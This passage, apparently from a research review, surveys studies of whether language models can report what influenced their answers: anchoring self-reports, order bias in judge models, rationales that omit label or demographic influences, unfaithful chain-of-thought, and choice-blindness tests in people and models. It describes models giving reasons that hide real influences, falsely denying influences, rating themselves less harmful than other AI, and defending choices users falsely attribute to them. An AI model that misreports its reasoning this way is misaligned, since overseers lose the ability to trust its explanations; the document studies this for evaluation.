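Part of this drop of more than 90 points comes from a change in scoring. For the new lists, the scorer accepted only explicit claims that the anchor had changed the answer, and rejected remarks that it might have changed the answer or that the model had resisted it. Abdi rescored a sample of 60 lists by the original, looser rule, and 42% to 79% counted as naming the anchor, depending on the group of trials. The new wording alone therefore lowered the rate by roughly 20 to 60 points.

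### Ten correct reports out of twenty-five

Abdi also compared each "did change" report with the estimate in the same trial, and counted an estimate as shifted if it lay at least 15% towards the anchor from that model's median answer without the anchor.

| | Anchor named | Anchor not named | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate shifted | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| Estimate not shifted | 15 | 321 | 336 |
| Total | 25 | 335 | 360 |

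The models named the anchor in 41.7% of the trials where their estimate shifted and 4.5% of the others. This 37-point gap would be zero if the models always gave the same answer, so their reports carry some information. But the models missed 14 of the 24 shifts, and in 15 of the 25 trials where they named the anchor, their estimate had not shifted.

The reports were right in 331 of 360 trials (91.9%), but this overall accuracy is misleading because a model that always denied any influence would have been right in 336 (93.3%).

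Because shifts were rare, the reports could be informative and still be wrong more often than right when they named the anchor. Only 24 of the 360 estimates (6.7%) shifted. The share was 40% when the model named the anchor and 4.2% when it did not. Suppose a judge model flipped on 45% of its pairs and reported flips at the same rates, claiming that order mattered for 41.7% of the pairs that flipped and 4.5% of those that did not. About 88% of these claims would be right, but the model would still miss 58% of the flips. No experiment has shown that reports about order reach these rates.

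Models named the anchor in 13 of 48 trials for the eight combinations of problem and model where it was effective, compared with 12 of 312 trials for the rest. Abdi gives a p-value below one in a million for this gap, but the test assumes that all 360 trials were independent, and each combination supplied six of them. A few problems on which a model behaved the same way every time could account for much of the result. A more cautious test, which compares combinations instead of trials, gives a p-value of 0.037 with the list first and 0.063 with the list last.

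The difference also depends on the strict scoring rule. Under the looser rule, the models mentioned the anchor more often where it had not been effective (79% against 63% with the list first, and 48% against 42% with the list last). The strict rule makes more sense because "I ignored the 54 million figure" mentions the anchor without admitting that it had an influence. But the scorer was itself a Claude model, and Abdi checked its judgments on only 20 of these lists, agreeing with it on all 20.

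### Copying a figure from the prompt

In seven of the eight combinations with an effective anchor, the model's median answer was exactly the anchor, though one of the reviews reproduced in the write-up counts only four. The model seems to have treated "some sources estimate" as a citation and repeated the figure. A model that reports this influence is right, but it needs no insight into its own processing to do so, because anyone can see that the answer matches the number in the prompt. Abdi did not ask an outside observer to guess which estimates the anchor had moved, so the experiment can't show privileged access. In the remaining combination, about Bitcoin's energy consumption, the anchor pulled the estimate only part of the way, and the model named the anchor in three of six trials.

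A single verdict can't reveal order bias, because a judge model that picks the first summary because of its position gives the same verdict as one that picks it on merit.

A better anchoring test would distinguish copying the anchor from shifting an estimate toward it. Jhang presented identical numbers either as the output of a random-number generator or as figures from a reliable source, and the same contrast would work for self-reports. A replication would also need more shifted estimates. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models with low confidence remain susceptible to anchors even when their answers are accurate. If the Claude models were confident about the Nile, that may be why so few of their estimates moved. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) offers a set of questions written to produce anchoring.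 The useful questions are ones a model can answer only approximately, rather than ones about invented quantities, for which the model Bose tested returned the anchor.

Asking for the report also changed the behaviour. In the "could bias" trials, the share of combinations with a shift of at least 15% fell from 13.3% to 8.3% when the list came first and to 6.7% when it came last. Measuring bias without asking for the report may therefore overstate the bias in the answers that the model is reporting on. When the list comes first, it could also influence the estimate directly, because a model that has just written that a figure changed its answer may then give an answer consistent with that claim.

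Abdi originally set out to test the timing of the report. The preregistered prediction was that models would name the anchor more often before giving an estimate than after. With the "could" wording, the prediction failed because both rates were at or near 100%, but this was a poor test of timing because rates that high leave no room for a difference. With the "did" wording, the split was 16 to 9 in the predicted direction, which is well within what chance would produce. It is still unknown whether a model reports differently once it has given an answer.

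In a control, Abdi replaced the anchor with an irrelevant line, "Survey item 47 of 50", and again asked what could bias the estimate. The models named this line in 24% of trials with the list first and 32% with the list last. They were evidently not listing every number they saw, but an outside observer would also consider a survey number a less likely influence than a false population figure. Like the useless hint in Maier's cord experiment, the line is something a respondent might wrongly credit. Abdi did not test it with the "did" wording, which could have shown how often models claim an influence that almost certainly had no effect.

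A single author published the study on a personal website and tested two models from one company. Its "peer reviewers" were four instances of Claude Opus 4.7, one of which raised the objection that led to the "did" experiment. The introduction still reports the timing effect that the results section rejects. For these reasons, the 41.7% figure needs replication before anyone relies on it. The wording effect is better supported because it is large under either scoring rule.

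### Whether models know their general tendencies

A model that cannot report what influenced a single answer might still describe its usual behavior accurately. Researchers had often tested this with human personality questionnaires, but human traits may be a poor way to describe a language model. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, instead wrote 300 items about language model behavior, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Twenty-five models answered each item 30 times. Their answers fell into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

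Contreras then collected 2,500 responses from the same models to 20 everyday prompts. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the responses on the five traits, and three judge models rated all 2,500. If the models' self-descriptions are accurate, the models that describe themselves as cautious should be the ones that raters find cautious.

The models' self-descriptions mostly did not match human ratings, with an average correlation of 0.09 over the five traits. People and judge models agreed much better with each other, with a correlation of 0.51, so there were real differences between the models that self-descriptions could have matched. For guardedness, the trait that people rated most reliably, the correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. Verbosity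 had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models this is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the models that called themselves wordy did not reliably write more words.

The models' self-descriptions were nevertheless very stable when Contreras repeated the same items, so the consistency of an answer does not indicate that it is correct. The consistency also disappeared when the format changed, since direct statements and short scenarios about the same tendencies produced unrelated rankings of the models.

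The trait of responsiveness covers adapting to the user, structuring answers and engaging with the request. Models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. Someone who had checked the questionnaire against judge models alone would have concluded that it worked fairly well.

Contreras could not establish why this happened. Differences in length, formatting and the use of exclamation marks did not explain it, and no judge had rated models from its own developer. The judges and the models they rated may have learned the same picture of a good assistant, which the models apply to themselves and the judges to others, but this is untested. The discrepancy may also be partly chance. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is barely significant (p = 0.042) in a single test without correction for multiple comparisons,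 and across all five traits the self-descriptions correlated with the judges' ratings at only 0.13 on average. For position bias, researchers can avoid this problem with a swap test, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how a model behaves.

None of the five traits is position bias, and the study compares models with one another. A model could also know how its own behaviour varies from one situation to the next. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with nine sets of behavioural tests, including tests of whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects and whether it lies under pressure. They asked each model to predict how often it would show a behaviour in each of many situations, and compared the predictions with measured rates. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning.

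When Blandfort and Pawar gave models only a description of the situation, the models' predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. This rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. The same models did as well or better when asked about "capable AI agents in general", with correlations of 0.16 from a description and 0.28 with the test questions. In a further comparison, a model's predictions about itself had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. The predictions seem to contain some information about how AI assistants behave, but almost none about how each model differs from the others.

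The models' self-reports could have captured more, since on some tests most of the measurable variation in behavior was specific to the individual model. The larger models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) did not describe themselves detectably more accurately than the smaller ones, although the uncertainty is wide enough to allow for a small improvement.

A model that relies on general knowledge of this kind would report the typical position bias, whichever way it leaned itself.

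### Flattering answers and the bias blind spot

Asking about "you" did change the answers in one consistent way. Working from a description, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results, so it is exploratory. The gap resembles the human bias blind spot. A judge model might understate its position bias for the same reason, since position bias is a fault in a judge, but nobody has tested this.

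In *What social stratifications in bias blind spot can tell us* (*Scientific Reports*), Bentley, Evans and Naughtin (2025) tested whether the ratings of others used to measure the bias blind spot depended on the social standing of the people being rated, in both language models and humans. They did not measure whether models could report that a bias had affected them. Both models and humans perceived people of lower educational, financial and social status more negatively, and the models did so significantly more. People were also less ready to recognise that AI might have this bias than that they might have it themselves.

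The study is evidence of social bias in how models rate people. It does not compare models' descriptions of their own biases with measurements of those biases, or examine the order of options.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* that models could pass tests with direct questions about social bias and still show bias in a word-association task. The models' fair-minded answers were therefore a poor guide to their other output. This finding may not apply to position bias, because developers have strong reasons to train models to give acceptable answers about social groups, but less reason to train them to deny preferring the second of two summaries.

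### The missing test

No published study appears to have asked several models for the direction and size of their own position bias and then checked the answers with swap tests.

Several research groups have measured position bias in models' choices without asking the models about it. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares versions of chatbot answers that contain advertising, tested eight judge models and reported separately how often swapping the order of the answers changed their verdicts and which position they favoured. Most leaned towards the second version, Llama-4-Maverick leaned towards the first, and GPT-5.4 had no detectable lean in its overall preferences. In *PerSo* (2026), where 15 models judged pairs of persuaders in random order, 12 chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time, while Gemma-27B and two DeepSeek models chose the second in 60% to 65.5% of cases. Adding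 a question about position bias to either study would have taken very little extra work.

The wording of that question needs care. If an experimenter asks "Do you tend to favour the first text or the second?", a model that always picks the first option will answer "the first", which is correct only because the bias affected this answer too. A model that always picks the last option will answer "the second" and be correct for the same reason. To avoid this, the experimenter could offer the two answers in both orders, or ask for numbers: "Suppose you compare 200 pairs of summaries like these, each in both orders. On how many pairs would you choose the first slot both times, the second slot both times, and the same summary both times?" For the judge in the worked example, the correct answer is 70, 20 and 110. These numbers give both the flip rate and the direction of the bias.

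The question has to describe the same task as the swap test. The model in *JEV versus LLMs* had nearly the same flip rate in two studies, but its average lean was 3.6 percentage points towards the second statement in one and close to zero in the other. The question and the test also have to use the same rules for ties. If a judge may answer "equal", a swap can turn a preference into a tie without reversing it. Zarei and colleagues count these cases separately.

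Researchers need to repeat the exact same prompt to separate the effect of order from chance. Without the repeats, a model that correctly expects to be inconsistent might get credit for knowing that order affects it. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of models that judge edited images, the judge qwen3.5 reversed its verdict on 60.9% of pairs when the order was swapped and on 10.5% when the same prompt was repeated.

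The models tested should include some that strongly favour the first position, some that strongly favour the second, and some with almost no bias. If they all favoured the same position, one stock answer would be right for all of them. Awuni and colleagues estimate that Gemma 2 follows the first position in about 88% of its choices, while Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always favoured the second position when order changed its verdict on summaries. The experimenter would have to measure both models again on one shared task. Each model should also answer the same question about AI judges in general and about the other models by name. If its answers about itself match its own swap results no better than these other answers do, it is drawing on general knowledge.

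With 25 models, a correlation between reported and measured lean must reach about 0.40 to be distinguishable from zero. Contreras calculates that reliably detecting a true correlation of that size would take about 50 models.

Reports about single verdicts need a further experiment. After each verdict, the experimenter would ask the model whether the order had changed its choice, using the "did" wording. With other kinds of bias, an experimenter can rerun the model on the same case without the suspect information, as *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) does for demographic details. Order can't be removed, because two texts in one prompt always come in some order. The experimenter would instead run each pair many times in both orders and estimate how much the order changes the chance of each verdict. These runs should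 include the question about order, since Abdi's results suggest that asking about a bias can weaken it. An outside observer, given the same pairs and verdicts and the judge's usual lean, would then guess where order had mattered most.

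## Whether a model's written reasoning mentions the order

Most users never ask a model what influenced its answer, but they do read the reasoning it writes, either the steps before its answer (its chain of thought) or the short rationale it attaches to a verdict. Both look like records of how the model decided, so a user might expect them to mention the order of the options whenever that order changed the result.

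### Examples whose answer was always "A"

Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this expectation in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Prompts for multiple-choice questions often begin with a few solved examples. Turpin's group reordered the options in these examples so that the right answer was always "A", then asked a new question. The models' answers moved towards "A", but their explanations seldom mentioned the pattern. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) describes such explanations as rationalising the choice without revealing the manipulation.

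This experiment is closer to a test of order bias than most later ones, but it is not a swap test. The models were influenced by a pattern across several examples, which a careful reader of the prompt could have pointed out. Because "A" was both a letter and the first position in the list, the result doesn't show whether the letter or the position influenced the models.

Models that reason at length before answering have the same problem. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. According to Marioriyad and colleagues, reasoning models in that study often followed the hint but rarely acknowledged it.

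Models vary widely in how often they mention planted material, though. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026) added distractions to 500 school maths problems: off-topic sentences, an irrelevant number close to the true answer (such as a number on a nearby sign), or a wrong answer attributed to a friend. Claude Sonnet 4 mentioned the planted material in 75.0% of 1,500 trials and GPT-4o in 13.0%. Answers rarely went from right to wrong. Claude's did in 18 trials, and it mentioned the material in 10 of them. GPT-4o's did in 19, and it mentioned the material in 4.

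In this study, the reasoning counted as mentioning the distraction only if it dismissed it with a word such as "irrelevant" or "ignore", or rebutted the friend's answer. A mention was therefore not an admission of influence. If the distraction caused Claude's ten errors, Claude dismissed something that was misleading it. A model can thus have a high mention rate and still give false reports about what influenced it.

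### Labels that changed verdicts

Judge models usually explain their verdicts, so it is easy to check whether they leave out an influence. In the 2025 study by Marioriyad and colleagues, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The prompt gave the texts invented labels, such as a date of 2025 for the first and 1950 for the second. The experimenters then swapped the labels without moving the texts.

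GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 72% of the time when that answer was labeled 2025 and 42% when it was labeled 1950, so at least 30 of its 100 verdicts must have changed. Swapping the labels shifted Gemini's choices by 16 points. Labels naming a human, a language model or an unknown source as the author shifted verdicts by 3 to 22 points. No rationale in any condition named the label as a reason. The judges cited clarity, fluency and completeness instead.

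*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) was a larger study that used six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Most acknowledgment rates were again at or near zero, but some were much higher.

| Judge | Label | Texts | Shift in verdicts (points) | Rationales naming the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date | Factual answers | 30 | 0% |
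| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Stories | 29 | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | Education | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Ethnicity | Factual answers | 3 | 46% |

(GPT-4o's date results are identical in the two studies, so they are probably the same data and not a replication.)

A rate of zero is easy to interpret because it covers every verdict, including those that changed. Higher rates are harder to interpret because they don't show whether the rationales that named the date were for verdicts the date had changed. This applies to Qwen, which named the date in 57% of its rationales on factual answers. Qwen also often named the ethnicity label, which had almost no overall effect.

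These cues were dates and facts about authors, so the experiments don't show whether judges mention position. They may also have contained a position bias that nobody could detect. In the 2025 study, Gemini chose the first story in 77% of pairs with one assignment of dates and 73% with the other. Either Gemini favoured the first position or the better stories happened to be there. Swapping the stories as well as the labels would have shown which explanation was right.

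A model's explanation can also change when its verdict does not. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small models judge pairs of paraphrases with the same content, with one paraphrase labelled as the work of a language model and the other as that of an older program. Among pairs with an unchanged verdict, the explanations written with labels differed from those written without them by an average of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. This figure is hard to believe, since texts with nothing in common should score about 0.5. The study's simpler measure, how often verdicts changed, is more convincing. When the experimenters showed false labels and then revealed the true ones, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. When the judges first had to write down evidence from the texts and could not edit it afterwards, they changed only 5% to 22%.

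### Searching for influences that a model leaves out

All of these experimenters chose the cue in advance. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated procedure that looks for unmentioned influences without a list of suspects. It works on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to interview an applicant, in four steps:

1. A language model reads 30 sample cases and proposes features that might sway a decision, such as an applicant's religion. It does not see how the model under test decided.
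2. For each feature, a language model writes two versions of every case, one that adds or strengthens the feature and one that removes it. A further check discards features whose two versions also differ in other ways, which removed 42% of the candidates.
3. The model under test decides on both versions, and the procedure counts the decisions that flip in each direction.
4. Another language model reads the reasoning behind the flipped decisions. If more than 30% of it cites the feature as a reason, the procedure drops the feature.

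The third step uses the direction of the flips, as in a swap test. If a feature has no effect, the flips should split roughly evenly between the two directions. Because the procedure tests many features, it divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of features under test, so each feature needs stronger evidence. To save effort, the procedure first discards features that the model routinely cites in its reasoning on the original cases.

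Arcuschin and colleagues applied this to seven models and three tasks.

| Task | Cases | Main influences that the reasoning rarely cited |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | Five models favoured women and five favoured applicants with names associated with Black people. QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers, although the job did not call for Spanish. |
| Loans | 2,500 | Five models favoured women. Three favoured applicants who wrote proficient English, and two of those also favoured a formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured members of minority religions. |
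| University admissions | 1,500 | Four models favoured applicants from ethnic minorities and three favoured women. |

The effects were small, between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, approved loans for members of minority religions 3.7 points more often. It cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where its decision flipped, so "unmentioned" here means "rarely mentioned".

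To check the method, the researchers gave a model hidden instructions to favour or disfavour certain features. The procedure flagged 34 of the 40 cases in which the model was told to keep the bias out of its reasoning, and correctly excluded all 40 in which it stated the bias openly. Detecting mentions is the less reliable step, since the language model used for it agreed with human readers 84% of the time.

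On the loan task, QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason at length, had as many unmentioned biases as a related model without that training. Grok 4.1 Fast was the most open of the seven models and often remarked on an applicant's likely background, but on loans it called such facts "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The procedure counts that remark as a mention and can drop the feature. If the fact did affect the decision, the remark would be a false denial, which is worse than not mentioning the fact, and the procedure would not report it.

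Order was not among the features tested, and each case described only one applicant, so there were no candidates to reorder. The method could easily be adapted to test order. The two versions of a case would be the same pair of texts in each order, and the decision would be whether a particular text wins. Someone would probably have to add order to the features by hand, because a model looking for relevant features of an application is unlikely to suggest it.

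### A correct reason in one order only

The best evidence about order itself comes from *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, October 2026), a study of how models judge research plans. The researchers took experiments from published machine-learning papers and made a second version of each with one serious flaw. The descriptions were about 1,050 words long, and the typical alteration changed 2% of the text. Models were shown 1,858 pairs in both orders and had to pick the sounder version.

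A model that is right in only one order changed its choice when the order changed, so the results give a flip rate. To check whether the correct choices in these flipped pairs were lucky, the researchers gave another model, Claude Opus 4.7, the reasoning behind each one and a description of the planted flaw, and asked whether the reasoning identified the flaw.

| Model | Flip rate | Correct choices in flipped pairs whose reasoning identified the exact flaw |
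|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 92.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 75.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 86.4% |

Across 19 models, the reasoning identified the exact flaw and why it mattered in 85.5% of 8,781 such cases. In nearly all the others, it cited the right part of the design but gave a different reason why it was flawed. The models were clearly not choosing the first text regardless of its content and then making up a justification.

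Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that some models solved easily in both orders, which raises the flip rates. They also ran each order only once, so some flips are random. But chance can't explain all of them, because when a model was right in only one order, it was usually the order with the sound design first.

Opus 4.6 might pick the sound design in a pair only when it comes first, reasoning that the second design gives the method access to its own test data. This reason is true and relevant, and any reader can confirm it from the text. But after the swap, the model picks the flawed design, which now comes first. Leaving random variation aside, its original choice depended on both the flaw and the order, but its reasoning mentioned only the flaw. Someone who grades the reasoning against the text would give it full marks and miss the order effect.

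A model's reasoning in one order sometimes contradicts its reasoning in the other. One altered design left certain failures out of a calculation. A model called this exclusion a red flag when the sound design came first, but praised it for solving the problem perfectly when the sound design came second. Ebadian and colleagues list such contradictions among seven recurring faults but do not count how often they occur. They tentatively suggest that the order effect arises because reading the flawed design first distorts how the model then judges the sound one.

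Order mattered even for pairs that a model got right in both orders. When the sound design came second, several models reported lower confidence and reasoned for longer. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus models. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported high confidence every time, so its confidence could not show the effect. The extra reasoning does not fully explain the lower confidence, since several models also reasoned for longer on pairs where their confidence stayed the same.

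A drop in confidence is a weak form of self-report, because it reflects the order even though the model doesn't mention the order. It is of little use to someone who sees only one verdict, because they can't tell whether "medium" confidence comes from the order or from a difficult pair.

Nobody scored whether the model's reasoning in this study mentioned order. The audit checked only whether the reasoning mentioned the flaw, and only for the order in which the model answered correctly.

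### Thousands of unread explanations

Hiring research offers a similar missed opportunity. Rozado (2025), in *The Strange Behavior of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better. The full account, *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026), covers 30,690 decisions across 70 professions. The models chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time. Twenty-one models favoured the first candidate, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking favoured the second.

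The models chose the first CV 63.5% of the time, so at least 27% of their choices would flip if the two CVs swapped places (63.5 minus 36.5). They chose the woman 56.9% of the time, which makes order a stronger influence than gender, and a search limited to personal characteristics would miss the larger bias. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) likewise found that position effects in hiring mostly exceeded gender effects. In that study, models favoured the first of two strong candidates and the later of two weak ones.

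The models wrote long answers arguing for their choices. Rozado's 2025 post describes these answers as articulate and superficially logical but not grounded in principled reasoning. That judgment rests on the pattern of choices, because Rozado used another model only to extract the chosen name from each answer. Rozado could also have counted how many answers mentioned the order of the CVs.

### Whether reasoning removes the bias

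Reasoning that doesn't mention order is incomplete only if order still had an effect, and the evidence conflicts on whether it does. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with extended reasoning, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode, were "almost immune" to position bias. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested a small judge, Qwen3-4B, whose verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped 91% of the time with reasoning and 83% without.

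*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found the opposite when four small models had to explain their reasoning before choosing. The estimated position bias grew in three of them, from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B, and reversed direction in the fourth. The paper suggests that written reasoning may rationalise the bias instead of reducing it. The flips in the altered-papers study also came from models that reasoned at length, some at their highest setting.

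Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. When a model can find the right answer by reasoning, order has little effect on its choice. Ebadian and colleagues kept only pairs that at least some models had failed on, and even on these, more reasoning led each model to answer correctly in both orders more often.

When a reasoning model doesn't mention order, it may have overcome the bias, or it may still be biased without saying so. Readers can't tell which from the text alone, and none of these studies counted mentions of order alongside the flips in the model's answers.

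### Silence is not denial

A rationale that doesn't mention order is not a report that order had no effect. Marioriyad and colleagues told model judges of factual answers to consider correctness and clarity and to give "a brief explanation of why this response is better". Coming first doesn't make a response better, so a judge that follows this instruction should not mention the response's position. A human referee would also discuss a paper's merits without mentioning that they read it first.

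The pattern of acknowledgments partly supports this reply. The date label shifted Qwen's verdicts by about as much for stories as for factual answers, but Qwen named it in only 5% of rationales for stories, compared with 57% for factual answers. A recent date is some reason to trust a factual answer but hardly any reason to prefer a story, so Qwen may have named the date where it could serve as an argument, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers talked about quality. The ethnicity labels don't fit this account well, because Qwen named them often even though they are no reason to prefer an answer.

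If the account is roughly right, rationales will hardly ever mention order, even when a model could detect its influence. An acknowledgment rate of zero for order would then be weak evidence about a model's self-knowledge. But anyone who reads rationales to check for order bias would still miss it.

One design compares the rationales a model gives for two versions of the same case. In an example from Arcuschin and colleagues, two loan applications differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same debts. Both rationales presented the finances as decisive, but the finances were identical. The rationales therefore not only left out a cause but also gave reasons that cannot explain why the decisions differed.

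The contradictory arguments about altered papers raise the same difficulty for order. But a model might argue both ways about a borderline pair even when given the same prompt twice. An experimenter would therefore count how often the model praises a feature in one order and condemns it in the other, and again compare that with how often it does so across exact repeats.

Another design is to ask the model for causes, as in Abdi's instruction to list whatever "actually changed" an estimate. A model that leaves out a real influence has then given an incomplete answer. A judge could first give its usual rationale and then say whether order changed its judgment, which would show whether it had left order out of the rationale because order was irrelevant to the merits.

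Arcuschin and colleagues point out that a model's chain of thought may omit some of the information behind its answer, even when the model needs that reasoning to solve the task. Reading the chain of thought instead of the final rationale therefore helps less than it might seem to, even though the model writes it before the verdict and it is not obviously a justification addressed to a user.

If a model writes "The order of the texts is irrelevant here," a swap test can contradict it. The studies by Sun and colleagues and by Arcuschin and colleagues count such dismissals as mentions. An experimenter studying order should score them separately, which requires no special design. For the flipped pairs, the experimenter should count how often the model said that order affected it, how often it said that order did not, and how often it said nothing about order.

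## Swapping a choice after it is made, in people and in models

A rationale can sound convincing even if it doesn't describe what led to a choice. Experimenters can test whether it does by secretly changing the choice and then asking for the reasons. Someone who explains a choice they never made cannot be reporting what led to it. Psychologists devised this method to study choice blindness, and researchers have since tried versions of it on language models. None of these experiments measured order bias, but the method could be adapted to do so.

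### Reasons for the wrong face

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked participants why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to give them the face they had rejected.

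Participants reported 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including those they reported in later interviews, they noticed at most 26%. They were no better at noticing swaps when the two faces looked very different. Having unlimited time to choose helped a little, but they still noticed no more than 27% of swaps between dissimilar faces.

Participants' explanations of swapped choices were about as detailed, emotional and confident as their explanations of real ones. Some explanations fit only the face they had been handed, as when a person who had chosen a blonde woman gave dark hair as the reason. Others fit only the face they had originally chosen, as when a person praised the woman's smile although the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Many were too general to assign to either face.

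Sorting reasons by the face they fit can identify a single false explanation, which the stocking study could not do.

### Noticing a swap without reporting it

A person who doesn't object to a swap may still know what they chose. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings* (Petitmengin and colleagues, 2013), an expert interviewer guided participants through describing some of their choices. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people can gain access to their decision processes through specific mental acts. But participants only need to know which face they chose to detect a swap, and a guided description may simply make that choice easier to remember.

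Forgetting does not fully explain why people miss the swaps. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate how likeable 20 faces were on a ten-point scale. They then showed people their ratings, with three altered by three points. People detected 40.5% of the alterations. Later, the experimenters revealed that some ratings had been false and asked for the original ones. People recalled their exact rating 46.2% of the time for faces whose ratings had been altered and 45.8% for the others, and gave the false rating in only about 3% of cases.

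The false ratings pulled people's recollections slightly towards them. Some people may also have rated the faces again instead of remembering their first ratings. Still, many who had not challenged a false rating could later give their original rating.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, looked for direct signs that people notice swaps they don't report. They ran the task on a computer, measured participants' pupils, and afterwards asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. In an experiment with colour photographs, 41 people reported 56% of swaps at the time and later identified 83% of those they had not reported. Their pupils widened more after swaps than after unaltered choices, even when they did not report the swap.

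Some participants said they kept quiet because they thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others because they assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Of the ten people who never objected, eight said they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen. Their false explanations don't necessarily show that they were mistaken about their own choices.

The case is weaker for faces. In a second experiment, 23 participants later identified only 29% of the face swaps they had not reported. Their pupils still widened after swaps they neither reported nor later identified. They may have noticed these swaps and forgotten them, since unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, or their pupils may have reacted to swaps they were not aware of. Grassi and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have different reasons for staying silent when an experimenter performs a card trick in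 front of them.

A political survey in Argentina found a similar mixture. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) moved people's answers to the opposite side of an agreement scale. People left 55% of 4,848 altered answers uncorrected, but were less confident in them than in their real answers. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection. A simpler explanation may be that people feel less sure of any answer near the middle of the scale, altered or not, since every altered answer was placed just past the middle.

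The 13% figure probably understates how often people notice a swap, because some may notice but be reluctant to speak up. That reluctance cannot explain every missed swap, though. In a thesis on choice blindness, Gabriel Vogel found that people still missed false feedback even when told to look for it.

### People who compare chatbot answers

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to a task closer to a judge model's, choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Developers pay annotators to make these choices and use them to train models. Wu had 50 such annotators judge 20 pairs each. For four of the pairs, Wu used the next page to show annotators the answer they had rejected, present it as their choice, and ask them to justify it.

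The annotators pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported. Of the 50 annotators, 39 reported none. Wu used language models to sort the written justifications, then checked the results by hand.

| What the justification did | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 9.0% |
| Fitted only the answer the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Fitted only the answer on the page | 21.0% |
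| Too vague to match either answer | 35.5% |

Clear confabulation was therefore less common than the 91% suggests. More people gave reasons that applied to their original choice, either because they remembered it and did not read the page closely or because they noticed the swap and ignored it. Nine people who had reported no swaps later described the manipulation in a questionnaire. The difference between unnoticed and unreported swaps matters for self-knowledge, though Wu argues that it doesn't matter for training data, since the wrong label goes into the data either way.

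### Models told that they chose the other answer

Wu then gave 200 pairs of answers to fifteen models. Each model chose Response A or Response B and explained why. In the next turn, the user misstated the model's choice (for example, "Great, so you preferred Response A" when it had chosen B) and asked what made that response stronger. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. In a pilot trial, DeepSeek-V3 first dismissed Response A as unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as focused, clear and relevant after the user said the model had preferred it.

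The models had an advantage over the people in the face experiment because their original choices were still in the conversation. A model could correct the user by reading its earlier message, "Choice: B". An outside observer could do this equally well from the transcript, so a correction is not evidence of self-monitoring, which would mean keeping track of a choice without reading the record.

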